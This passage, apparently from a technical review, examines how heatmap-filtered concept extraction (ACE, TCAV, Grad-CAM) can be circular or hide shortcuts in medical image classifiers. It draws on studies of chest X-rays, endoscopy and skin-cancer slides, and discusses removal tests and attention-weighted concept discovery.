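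TCAV also normally gets its vector from a trained linear model rather than a difference of averages. With the weights (2, −1), a difference of (2, 3) gives a sensitivity of 1. If the first feature varied so much between examples that the linear model gave it only a quarter of the weight, the vector would be (0.5, 3) and the sensitivity −2. So outside the simple case, the filter may push concept scores upwards without determining them, and measuring how far it pushes them requires an experiment.

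### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscience has a similar problem, called circular analysis or double dipping. Kriegeskorte and colleagues drew attention to it in 2009. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as choosing parts of the data after the fact, by a criterion related to the result, and then testing that result on the same data.

In its example, researchers record neurons before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then divide the neurons by their earlier activity, and the less active group appears to have become more active. Random variation alone could produce this result, because a more typical measurement tends to follow an unusually low one.

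A closer parallel to the heatmap filter comes from brain imaging, where researchers sometimes analyse only the regions that respond most to a task. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of how brain regions interact during memory recall, avoided this by analysing the whole brain. The regions with the largest increases in activity were almost absent from the networks it found, so preselecting regions by activity would have given very different results. The equivalent for concept extraction is to run ACE on the complete images as well and check which important concepts the filter removed.

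The comparison with neuroscience is imperfect because double dipping there typically turns random variation into an apparent effect, which fresh data can expose. In the derivation, the same classifier weights determine both the selection and the score, so the sensitivity stays positive on new images too.

### When the selection is legitimate

A researcher could reply that the filter is meant to restrict concepts to regions the classifier uses. On this view, Grad-CAM finds the evidence and ACE sorts it into groups that a person can recognise, which a heatmap of a single image cannot do. The groups remain useful even if their TCAV scores add nothing.

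This is a good defence of using the filter to organise a heatmap, but it depends on the heatmap being right, and the concepts can't confirm this. It also covers only evidence for the class, since the filter removes evidence against it.

Problems arise when a researcher presents high concept scores as confirmation of the heatmap or compares filtered and unfiltered ACE by TCAV score. That comparison favors the filtered version whether or not its concepts are better.

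### Tests for the filter

One can check for circularity directly by replacing the classifier's final weights with random numbers and running the whole procedure again. The derivation doesn't depend on training, so the random classifier should also get perfect TCAV scores, as long as the rescaled heatmaps still select some regions. If the scores stay high, the original scores are weak evidence of what the original classifier learned.

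A researcher can test whether the heatmap's regions are better than random ones by moving each image's mask to a random place within the same organ and extracting concepts again. This keeps the mask's area and shape the same, as well as the amount of black in the image. The researcher then needs to compare the two sets of concepts using a score other than TCAV, such as how much hiding the concepts changes the prediction.

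Karimov and colleagues ran a similar control for regions chosen by anatomy. They trained classifiers on boxes meant to contain four named heart structures, and on boxes of the same sizes placed at random in the heart. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.796 for the named boxes and 0.765 for the random ones, but 84 children were too few to establish a difference that small. For one structure, only one of the 162 locations marked by doctors was in the slices the classifier received. Good accuracy did not show that the classifier was using the structure the box was named after, and the same caution applies to names given to concepts.

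After learning concepts from filtered images, the researcher can test them on held-out images that have not been filtered. The researcher divides these images into segments, finds the segments that match each concept and hides them. If the prediction changes, the segments matching the concept contain evidence in places that Grad-CAM did not select. The test also shows whether the concept recurs outside the images it was learned from.

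If a second attribution method selects different regions from Grad-CAM, the concepts may depend more on the choice of method than on the classifier. HiResCAM can't serve as the second method for a network that averages its feature maps, because the two methods then produce identical maps. Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP by measuring how strongly each concentrated its highlighting on the chest. For DenseNet-121, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's and SHAP's measurements was 0.66 to 0.79, depending on the hospital, but LIME's correlation with either method was at most 0.45. For their vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately with each other, and Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both. Disagreement between methods shows that a result is fragile, but not which method is right.

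The best way to score a concept without circularity is to hide its regions and run the classifier again, because the new prediction does not come from the heatmap. The researcher has to hide the regions in the image itself. In a network that averages its feature maps, deleting a value from the last layer lowers the score by exactly the share the heatmap already gives it, so scoring concepts that way would also be circular.

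A removal test also needs a comparison, since hiding any part of a scan may change the prediction. Jaheen measured the effect of filling in each lesion from the surrounding tissue, then subtracted the average effect of filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. Karimov and colleagues hid small cubes at sites marked by doctors and at other sites equally far from the centre of the scan. Their classifier relied 1.8 to 4.1 times more on three of the four marked structures than on the comparison tissue, with no clear difference for the fourth. This result is stronger evidence of what the classifier used than its Grad-CAM maps were.

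The choice of replacement pixels can change the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared attribution methods on a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans. The table shows the methods' Deletion scores, where lower is better. The black and white fills were far outside the scans' normal range of brightness. With attention masking, the transformer ignores the removed patches.

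| Order of removal | Black | Lowest brightness in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Neither method differed much from random order with the black fill. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random, and Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM. This is consistent with Draelos and Carin's proof, which does not cover transformers, but it means that replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM won't improve every filter. The transformer's accuracy was only 57%, so the ranking may differ for a better classifier.

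The shape of the removed area also affects the result of a removal test. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which tests a more detailed heatmap on brain scans, notes that removing scattered pixels disrupts an image less than removing a solid blob. The test can therefore favour Grad-CAM's broad, smooth regions over a more precise map. A fair test of the heatmap filter would hide areas of the same size and shape for every method.

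## Printed markers and instruments: when the classifier uses the background

Removal tests can also show whether a classifier uses the background that a filter deletes, as medical image classifiers often do. Hospitals leave traces in their images and differ in the share of their patients who are ill, so a classifier that recognises the hospital can partly predict the diagnosis.

### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

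Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. Of these X-rays, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for DenseNet-121 classifiers trained on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both.

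| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. AUC measures how often a classifier ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, and in the pooled images most ill patients came from Mount Sinai and most healthy ones from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

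The score fell to 0.815 in Indiana, where hospital differences no longer helped. That estimate is imprecise because the images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The classifier still did at least as well there as classifiers trained on images from a single hospital, so the pooled test had mainly overstated its accuracy.

Zech and colleagues then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and NIH, using training sets of 20,000 patients with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

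To find out which parts of an X-ray identify the hospital, the researchers trained another network to classify X-rays by hospital. It correctly classified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Class activation maps highlighted the image corners and the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. But in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the map's 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so the signal was not limited to the tokens.

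No mask can remove a signal this widespread. A lung mask would delete the token but keep any traces of scanning or image processing in the lungs. A person can't easily see such traces, so concepts extracted from those lungs would look like ordinary tissue.

Training on images from a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. On the test images, a network identified without error whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

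### COVID-19 classifiers and the marker swap

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) examines the consequences.

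DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets. The first combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second combined 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, which should have made the sources more alike. They trained DenseNet-121 classifiers on each dataset and tested them on both.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
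|---|---|---|
| Publications, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing scores 0.5, the first classifier lost about half its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did classifiers tested with stricter labels, which counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

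Expected Gradients, an attribution method that compares an image with many reference images, sometimes highlighted the lungs. It also highlighted side markers, image edges and the diaphragm. To check whether the markers affected the prediction, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray.

In the negative X-ray, the swap raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, which is a change in probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. In the positive X-ray, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of about 99%.

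The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. The effect is therefore unlikely to have come simply from pasting something into the image. But the result comes from one pair of images, so it doesn't show how often a marker has such a large effect.

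In a news article from the researchers' department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek warned that a classifier may seem to work well on a few X-rays, with its problems visible only across many. This is a good argument for concept extraction, which can group the same marker across hundreds of images, provided the filter has not already deleted it.

Testing a classifier at another hospital won't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If such a feature is related to the diagnosis at both hospitals, the classifier can use it without losing accuracy at the second.

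### One X-ray under three filters

Suppose an X-ray shows a cloudy patch of pneumonia in one lung and an R marker printed in a corner. The network averages its feature maps, so each region contributes an exact share of the class score. It then adds a constant of −5 and classifies the image as pneumonia if the total is above zero. Suppose also that only the patch and the marker contribute, and that erasing the marker removes only its share.

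| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the patch | 3 | 4 |
| Contribution of the marker | 4 | 1.5 |
| Class score | 2 | 0.5 |
| Class score without the marker | −2 | −1 |
| Marker's heatmap value, with the maximum set to 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Region available with no filter | whole image | whole image |
| Region available with a lung mask | lungs | lungs |
| Region available with a Grad-CAM mask, τ = 0.5 | patch and marker | patch |

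Both classifiers need the marker to diagnose pneumonia. The lung mask removes the marker for both because it lies outside the lungs. The Grad-CAM mask keeps it for classifier A but removes it for classifier B, where its Grad-CAM value is below the threshold. A researcher would see only lung concepts for classifier B and might conclude that it bases its diagnosis on the lungs.

Lowering τ to 0.3 would keep the marker for B, but any single threshold can still discard a region that changes the diagnosis. The filter compares each region's contribution with the strongest one, while the diagnosis depends on the total, so even a small contribution can push the total over the decision boundary.

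The heatmap filter also removes any marker that counts against the diagnosis, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. One example is the marker that DeGrave and colleagues moved into the positive X-ray. To find such markers, a researcher has to repeat the procedure for the opposite class.

Even without a filter, ACE can miss a marker that appears in only some of the images. Suppose 10 of 50 X-rays have one, and each marker yields three segments, one at each of ACE's resolutions. These 30 segments come from a fifth of the images, and there are fewer segments than images, so the group fails all three of ACE's tests for keeping it.

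A lung mask does not remove every shortcut, because some lie inside the chest. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. A lung mask would keep much of the drain, and a classifier that relied on the drain could miss pneumothorax in patients who have not yet been treated.

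A heatmap focused on the chest doesn't show that a prediction is sound. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, DenseNet-121's heatmaps for positive predictions were concentrated on the chest at all three sites, whether the predictions were right or wrong. The median concentration was 1.55 to 1.67 times what evenly spread highlighting would give. A heatmap filter could therefore extract chest concepts that are just as tidy from false positives as from true positives.

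### Cropping the classifier's own input

A researcher can also remove the background before training the classifier. In *Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation*, Azimi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a segmentation network to find the lungs and cropped each X-ray to a box around them. They preferred a box to an exact outline because segmentation networks tend to miss diseased parts of the lung.

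Two classifiers were trained to separate normal X-rays from those with pneumonia or COVID-19, one on full images and the other on cropped ones. Each was then tested on both the full and cropped versions of the same 1,579 images.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Share of abnormal images detected | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 0.946 | 0.935 | 0.942 |
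| Full | Cropped | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.783 |
| Cropped | Cropped | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| Cropped | Full | 0.928 | 0.860 | 0.974 |

The classifiers were equally accurate on the type of image they were trained on. When Azimi and colleagues tested each classifier on the other's type of image, accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points for the full-image classifier and 1.8 for the cropped-image classifier. They concluded that the full-image classifier had relied on irrelevant regions. Selected Grad-CAM heatmaps support this. In some cases, the full-image classifier classified an abnormal X-ray correctly, but the heatmap highlighted the spine.

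The accuracy figures alone don't show whether the full-image classifier relied on the background. Besides removing background, cropping enlarges the lungs and changes their position in the image, and this classifier wasn't trained on such images. Replacing the background while keeping the lungs the same size would have separated these effects. The cropped-image classifier also missed 14% of abnormal cases on full images, twice as many as on cropped ones. Azimi and colleagues didn't test either classifier on a separate hospital's images, so the study doesn't show whether cropping would prevent the losses that Zech and DeGrave found.

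Cropping can remove useful information too. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compared original X-rays with tightly and loosely masked ones in two types of network. A ResNet-50 trained on the originals had the best average AUC, 0.794. Loose masks lost less information than tight ones.

Cropping the input produces a new classifier that cannot use a marker outside the box, so concepts from inside the box cover all of its input. Filtering the concepts with a heatmap leaves the original classifier unchanged, and it continues to use the marker whether or not the marker appears among the concepts. Other researchers keep the full image but train the classifier to rely on anatomy, which also produces a new model and doesn't explain the original.

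### Instruments in the bowel

In endoscopy, the shortcut may be a surgical instrument in the middle of the picture. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compared three explanation methods in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*. They trained a ResNet-152 to label images as normal or abnormal, and it reached an accuracy of 95.3% on held-out images and 88.0% on 100 images from other collections. Their concepts were polyps, which are a sign of disease, and instruments, which appear in both classes and should have little effect on the classification.

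Besides Grad-CAM and TCAV, the researchers used concept relevance propagation (CRP). CRP assumes that each channel of the network represents a concept, calculates how much that channel contributes to a prediction, and produces a heatmap for it alone. They looked for the polyp and instrument channels among those with the largest weights in the concept activation vectors.

TCAV and CRP gave different results for instruments. With TCAV, polyps scored 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class, and instruments were not significant for either class. With CRP, instruments counted as evidence for "normal" in the example images.

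Storås and colleagues then pasted insertion tubes into images without instruments. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. The tubes pushed predictions towards "normal", as CRP had indicated. Some of the fall may be because a tube covered a lesion or looked unnatural. Pasting in patches of healthy bowel, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches, would help measure that effect.

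The derivation in the previous section suggests why TCAV missed the instruments. Its assumptions hold for a standard ResNet-152 when the concept vectors come from the last convolutional layer, as they did here. The gradient is then the same for every image, so each vector's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The polyp scores fit this pattern. The researchers trained 20 vectors per concept, so if 12 of the instrument vectors scored 1 and the other 8 scored 0, the average would be 0.6, too close to 0.5 to be significant.

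An insignificant result could therefore mean that the vectors pointed in inconsistent directions, even if instruments strongly affected the predictions. This is plausible because the effect varied between instruments, and a single "instrument" concept would combine opposite effects. For example, the classifier associated instruments marked with the number 20 with the abnormal class.

A heatmap filter would probably also have hidden the problem. In an abnormal image, a tube that counts as evidence for "normal" tends to get a negative value in the "abnormal" heatmap, so the filter would remove the object that makes the classifier miss the disease.

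The researchers had cropped the images because earlier versions of the classifier reacted to black corners, but a concept of black edges and text was still highly relevant to the abnormal class.

Five experienced gastroenterologists reviewed the explanations. Three were positive about Grad-CAM, which the group found easy to interpret, and three about the TCAV scores. Only two liked the CRP heatmaps, and several participants considered the extra information a barrier to clinical use. Four wanted explanations of some kind, and the fifth thought they were more useful to scientists than to doctors during a procedure.

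The TCAV scores matched the doctors' expectations, and one doctor thought such scores could help check whether a classifier uses the right patterns. But TCAV had missed the effect of the instruments, so an explanation that agrees with medical knowledge can reassure doctors while overlooking a fault. CRP was less popular but more useful for finding the error, which suggests that developers and doctors may need different explanations.

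### Auditing what the filter discards

A researcher who uses a heatmap filter can check the deleted region with a simple audit:

1. Divide the complete images into segments and run ACE separately on those that lie mostly outside the mask. This gives the discarded region its own concepts, without adding black areas to the images.
2. In new images, replace the segments of each discarded concept with the corresponding area from an image that lacks it. Record how much the class score changes and how often the diagnosis changes.
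3. Repeat the replacement with random patches of the same size and shape from the discarded region.
4. Alter the whole discarded region at once, in case the classifier uses several features that can substitute for one another.

For classifier B in the three-filter example, replacing the marker would lower the score by 1.5 and reverse the diagnosis, while replacing an empty corner would change nothing. The audit would reveal the shortcut that the filter had hidden. The audit should include every discarded concept, whatever its TCAV score, because TCAV failed to detect the instruments.

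In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) carried out a version of the last step. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained DenseNet-121 classifiers for five conditions. For every condition, the classifiers trained on full images did better on X-rays with the lungs blacked out than on X-rays showing only the lungs.

Part of this difference may come from the masking. An X-ray with the lungs blacked out looks more like a normal X-ray than a pair of lungs on a black background, and the blacked-out area still reveals the lungs' outline. The researchers therefore removed a box around the lungs and trained new classifiers on what was left, which still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. For pneumonia, a model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached an AUC of 0.60.

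The audit has to run the original classifier on the altered images, because a retrained classifier may use features that the original ignored. Sourget and colleagues tried both retraining and running the original. The classifiers trained without the box scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on full images from NIH, which suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to PadChest.

Someone with medical knowledge must then decide whether a discarded feature is a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues showed a radiology resident images with the lungs removed, and he found two of the 35 instances of the conditions in them. One was an enlarged heart, a legitimate sign that remains visible outside a lung mask. His difficulty with the rest suggests that the classifiers were using features radiologists don't normally rely on.

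The masks also need to be similar for both classes. Sourget and colleagues trained a glaucoma classifier on only the optic disc in retinal photographs, and slightly enlarged the masks for the glaucoma images only. The AUC rose to 1.0, although the disease had not changed. An auditor who uses larger masks for ill patients could therefore mistake the effect of mask size for an effect of the background.

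The audit can still miss a signal present in both the kept and discarded regions, such as the hospital traces that Zech and colleagues found in most parts of the image. If a researcher alters the discarded region, the classifier can still recognise the hospital from the lungs. Comparing the AUC on pooled images with the AUC within each hospital helps detect such a signal without a heatmap. In Zech and colleagues' data, the gap between the two AUCs was a clear warning.

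## Microscope slides: concept extraction where no foreground is obvious

In a chest X-ray, researchers can at least start by looking for background outside the lungs, but microscope slides have no such boundary. They scan slides of stained tissue and cut the scans into small square tiles for a classifier. A tile may contain nothing but tissue, and the sign of disease may be the tissue's texture, how densely its cells are packed or what surrounds a tumour.

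### Tissue around the tumour

Basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, grows in islands of cells. The stroma, the supporting tissue around them, often shrinks away from the islands and has a characteristic texture, according to *Nodular and Micronodular Basal Cell Carcinoma Subtypes Are Different Tumors*. A mask drawn tightly around the cancer cells would remove these signs. Even so, *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes a model's attention to stroma as "leakage".

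An expert's outline may also miss what the network uses. Kimeswenger, Tschandl and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial neural networks and pathologists recognize basal cell carcinomas* that neural networks and pathologists rely on different tissue patterns.

Immune cells are another difficult case. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) compared pixel-level heatmaps with thousands of cells that a pathologist had labelled. Their melanoma classifier assigned some positive evidence to immune cells that had moved into the tumour. Excluding the two tiles with such cells raised the AUC for finding cancer cells to 0.94. Because immune cells often accompany a tumour, a classifier may learn to detect them instead of the cancer. A researcher who removed them as background would not discover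 this.

Tissue that seems irrelevant can matter in training too. Hägele and colleagues left dead tissue, which is common on slides but doesn't distinguish cancer from healthy tissue, out of the training data for one melanoma classifier. In half of the dead regions they examined, the classifier's heatmaps marked the tissue as evidence for cancer.

### Five networks and a second opinion

Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, adapted these experiments to test ACE. They ran it on complete tiles, without a filter, and used heatmaps as a separate check. They studied five small convolutional networks in four skin-cancer settings and introduced a known bias into four of the networks.

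| Planted bias | Task | What the researchers did | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Melanoma or another skin cancer | Evened out colour differences between two collections | 94.3% | 0.991 |
| Class sampling ratio | Squamous cell carcinoma or no cancer | Halved the chance of drawing a tumour tile | 70.8% | 0.625 |
| Measurement | Melanoma or another skin cancer | Left the colour differences in place | 100% | 1.0 |
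| Sampling | Basal cell carcinoma or no cancer | Excluded slides containing a deep, collagen-rich layer of skin | 87.5% | 1.0 |
| Class-correlated | Early, surface-level carcinoma or no cancer | Drew a small red square on every tumour tile | 100% | 1.0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Two of the biased networks scored perfectly because the test tiles contained the same bias as the training tiles.

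The squamous cell results come from very few tiles. The test set contained ten of the 60 slides, and the reported rates match a test on six cancerous and four non-cancerous tiles. If so, the biased network classified seven of the ten tiles correctly and the unbiased network eight.

The heatmaps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail to Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation traces gradients from the class score back to the pixels and sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM heatmap *L^c* to the size of the image and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map *B*:

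$$G^c(x,y) = L^c(x,y)\times B(x,y)$$

Suppose the Grad-CAM value is 0.8 across a patch of tissue, while *B* is 0.5 at the dark rim of a nucleus and 0.05 in the pale area beside it. The products are 0.4 and 0.04, so the final map outlines the nucleus and the pale area almost disappears, even though the Grad-CAM value is the same in both places.

This sharpness can mislead, because Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. A clear outline of the nuclei may therefore show where the stain has edges but give little information about what the network learned. Sauter and colleagues kept the method because later work had criticised those tests. Their networks use Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and they don't explain how they adapted guided backpropagation to it.

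For the network without a planted bias, ACE returned one concept for melanoma and one for the other cancers. The nuclei in both were similar in size, shape and colour, and the most obvious difference was in the area around them. Guided Grad-CAM mainly showed nuclei for the other cancers and a grooved pattern for melanoma, so a reader could easily have concluded that the nuclei decided the diagnosis. Sauter and colleagues also worried that the cells in both concepts resembled immune cells, which can appear in either group of cancers.

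### What each method found

The red square was the easiest bias to find. One of ACE's concepts consisted entirely of patches containing the square, and plain Grad-CAM highlighted the same corner. Guided Grad-CAM highlighted the square too, but also cells across the whole tile, which a reader might have mistaken for evidence. Four concepts had the maximum TCAV score of 1 for cancer, so ACE's scores alone did not distinguish the square. Someone still had to look at the patches and recognise that one of the concepts wasn't biological.

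For the measurement bias, ACE found one significant concept. Its patches varied in cell shape and texture but all came from the same collection, which Sauter and colleagues confirmed by listing where each patch came from. The shared origin is weak evidence that the network was using colour, because all the melanoma slides came from one collection and all the others from the second, so a concept based on real signs of melanoma would also have come from a single collection. The variety of cells is a better clue. Guided Grad-CAM highlighted the lower edge of the tile for both classes, which suggested that something was wrong, but a heatmap can't isolate a stain that covers the whole tile.

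The sampling bias changed the balance of concepts from four for cancer and one for healthy tissue in the unbiased network to one for cancer and five for healthy tissue in the biased one. Some of those five showed collagen from the layer that the researchers had excluded from training. Collagen is poor evidence of health, since a tile can contain both collagen and cancer. The heatmaps also revealed the bias, because the biased network responded to non-cancerous tissue that drew no response from the unbiased one. For the unbiased network, however, the heatmaps highlighted the edges of healthy tiles, where there was nothing to find.

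The class sampling ratio produced a similar shift. All the unbiased network's concepts supported cancer, but only one of the biased network's five did. The tissue in the two networks' concepts looked alike, which suggests that the biased network had learned the right patterns but linked them to the wrong class. Guided Grad-CAM showed that the network was malfunctioning but did not reveal this mistake. The bar charts of ACE's scores looked nearly the same for this bias and the sampling bias, so the scores could not be used to tell the two apart. The number of concepts per class also depends on how many clusters the researcher requests, so a shift in that number is weaker evidence than the content of the patches.

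ACE cannot detect a bias that depends only on position, because it displays segments cut out of their tiles and a viewer can't see where they came from. Sauter and colleagues therefore left out an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues had used tiles labelled according to the cell at the centre, and heatmaps had shown that the network focused there.

### What a filter might have hidden

Sauter and colleagues did not test a heatmap filter. Such a filter would probably have kept the red square, since Grad-CAM highlighted it, and might have made the square more obvious by removing the cells.

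A filter based on the "cancer" heatmap would probably have hidden the sampling bias. Collagen counted as evidence against cancer, and Grad-CAM sets such evidence to zero. The same would apply to the cancerous tissue that the network with the skewed sampling ratio had linked to the healthy class. A researcher could recover both by repeating the procedure with the "healthy" heatmap.

With the measurement bias, the filter would have kept a strip along the lower edge of each tile. The strip would still contain the stain, so the bias could still appear in the concepts. But the researcher would have less tissue to compare and might attribute the result to an artefact at the edge. A hand-drawn tumour mask would fail differently, since it would remove the collagen and probably the square but keep the stain.

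### Technical problems and unintuitive concepts

ACE needed several changes before it worked on tissue. When Sauter and colleagues clustered features from the convolutional layers, ACE grouped patches by their position in the tile, so they switched to a fully connected layer near the end of the network, as Fang and colleagues had done for corneas.

That choice probably explains why nearly every significant concept scored exactly 1. Each vector's TCAV score tends towards 0 or 1 this close to the output, as in the endoscopy study. The one exception averaged 0.91 over 100 runs with a standard deviation of 0.29, which is what 91 scores of 1 and nine of 0 would give. We can therefore use the scores to tell which class a concept supported, but not to rank concepts by importance.

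The grey fill around the segments caused a more serious fault. The networks treated the outline of a segment as a sign of cancer, and some concepts scored highly for the wrong class. Guided Grad-CAM helped expose this fault because, when applied to the patches, it highlighted their outlines instead of the tissue. The researchers solved the problem by covering random parts of the training images with grey, so that the networks learned to ignore it. A hospital would have to retrain a classifier it already uses to apply this fix.

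They also chose the number of clusters by trial and error. Too many produced duplicate concepts, and too few produced mixed ones. Since they knew which bias they had planted, they may have recognised a good setting more easily than someone searching for an unknown bias would.

Sauter and colleagues expected concepts to be more intuitive than heatmaps, but found some of them less so. Anyone can recognise stripes or the colour red in a photograph, but these patches were small and required knowledge of pathology. The bar charts of concept scores seemed especially abstract from a clinical perspective. The researchers were reporting their own impression and did not test the explanations on other pathologists. They conclude that ACE is valid for finding biases that don't depend on location, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that ACE can reveal large, planted biases in one network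 design to people who know what to look for.

### Weighting tiles by learned attention

Many slide classifiers don't learn from labelled tiles. A whole slide may contain tens of thousands of tiles and have only one label, such as whether the tumour carries human papillomavirus (HPV). Multiple-instance learning handles this by combining the features of all the tiles into one set for the slide. In the common version that *GCE-MIL* (2026) describes, the model gives each tile *i* a score *a_i*, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the features *h_i* using those weights:

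$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad h_{\text{slide}}=\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The model uses these weights, called attention, to make its prediction, whereas a researcher calculates a Grad-CAM heatmap from gradients afterward. An attention weight sets how much a tile contributes to the average, but doesn't show whether the tile supports a class. Suppose two tiles have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and a linear final layer would score them −1 and 6 separately. Their contributions to the class score are −0.8 and 1.2. The tile with more attention counts against the class, so Grad-CAM's rule of discarding negative evidence would remove it.

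Attention also has weaknesses as an explanation, because training adjusts its weights to improve classification, not to identify good evidence. *ReaMIL* (2026) points out that tiles with low attention may still predict the label. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) considers attention maps unfaithful and cites an alternative design whose predictions split exactly into contributions from each region. Even an accurate map does not show what the model has recognised in a tile. *SCALE* (2026) adds that the relevant patterns can extend across a whole slide.

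Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR-HPV*, combined attention with concept discovery to address that gap. They took a trained model that predicts HPV status in head and neck cancer and clustered its tile features into ten concepts. First they rescaled the attention weights to average 1 within each slide. Their version of k-means then chooses the cluster centres *μ* that minimise the weighted squared distances, where *c(i)* is the cluster of tile *i*:

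$$\sum_i \alpha_i \left\lVert h_i-\mu_{c(i)}\right\rVert^2$$

For example, if a cluster contains two tiles with feature values of 0 and 10 and weights of 1.5 and 0.5, its centre is 2.5 instead of 5. The weighting is gentler than a mask because every tile still belongs to a concept. But a pattern that appears only in tiles with almost no attention is unlikely to form its own concept.

The weighting did not remove the background. A clinician identified five of the ten concepts. Only two were types of tumour, basaloid (typical of HPV-positive cancer) and keratinising (typical of HPV-negative cancer). The other three were inflammation and two kinds of stroma.

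Qin and colleagues also ran the method without weights. They described each slide by the share of its tiles in each of ten concepts and used these shares to predict its HPV status. The table gives the average AUC over ten splits of the data. The first four rows are for head and neck cancer, with four slide models. The last two rows use concepts from CLAM, the main model.

| Test | Original model | Weighted concepts | Unweighted concepts |
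|---|---|---|---|
| HPV status, CLAM | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| HPV status, ABMIL | 0.879 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| HPV status, TransMIL | 0.899 | 0.863 | 0.841 |
| HPV status, MHMIL | 0.879 | 0.859 | 0.879 |
| HPV status in cervical cancer | 0.684 | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| Survival | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

Unweighted concepts did better in four of the six tests, but every gap is smaller than the variation between splits (standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.14 for the concept versions). On another set of head and neck slides, all HPV-negative, accuracy was 0.824 with weights and 0.896 without. That test is weak evidence, because a classifier that always answered "negative" would score 1. Overall, the results give no clear reason to expect attention weighting to preserve more of the predictive information.

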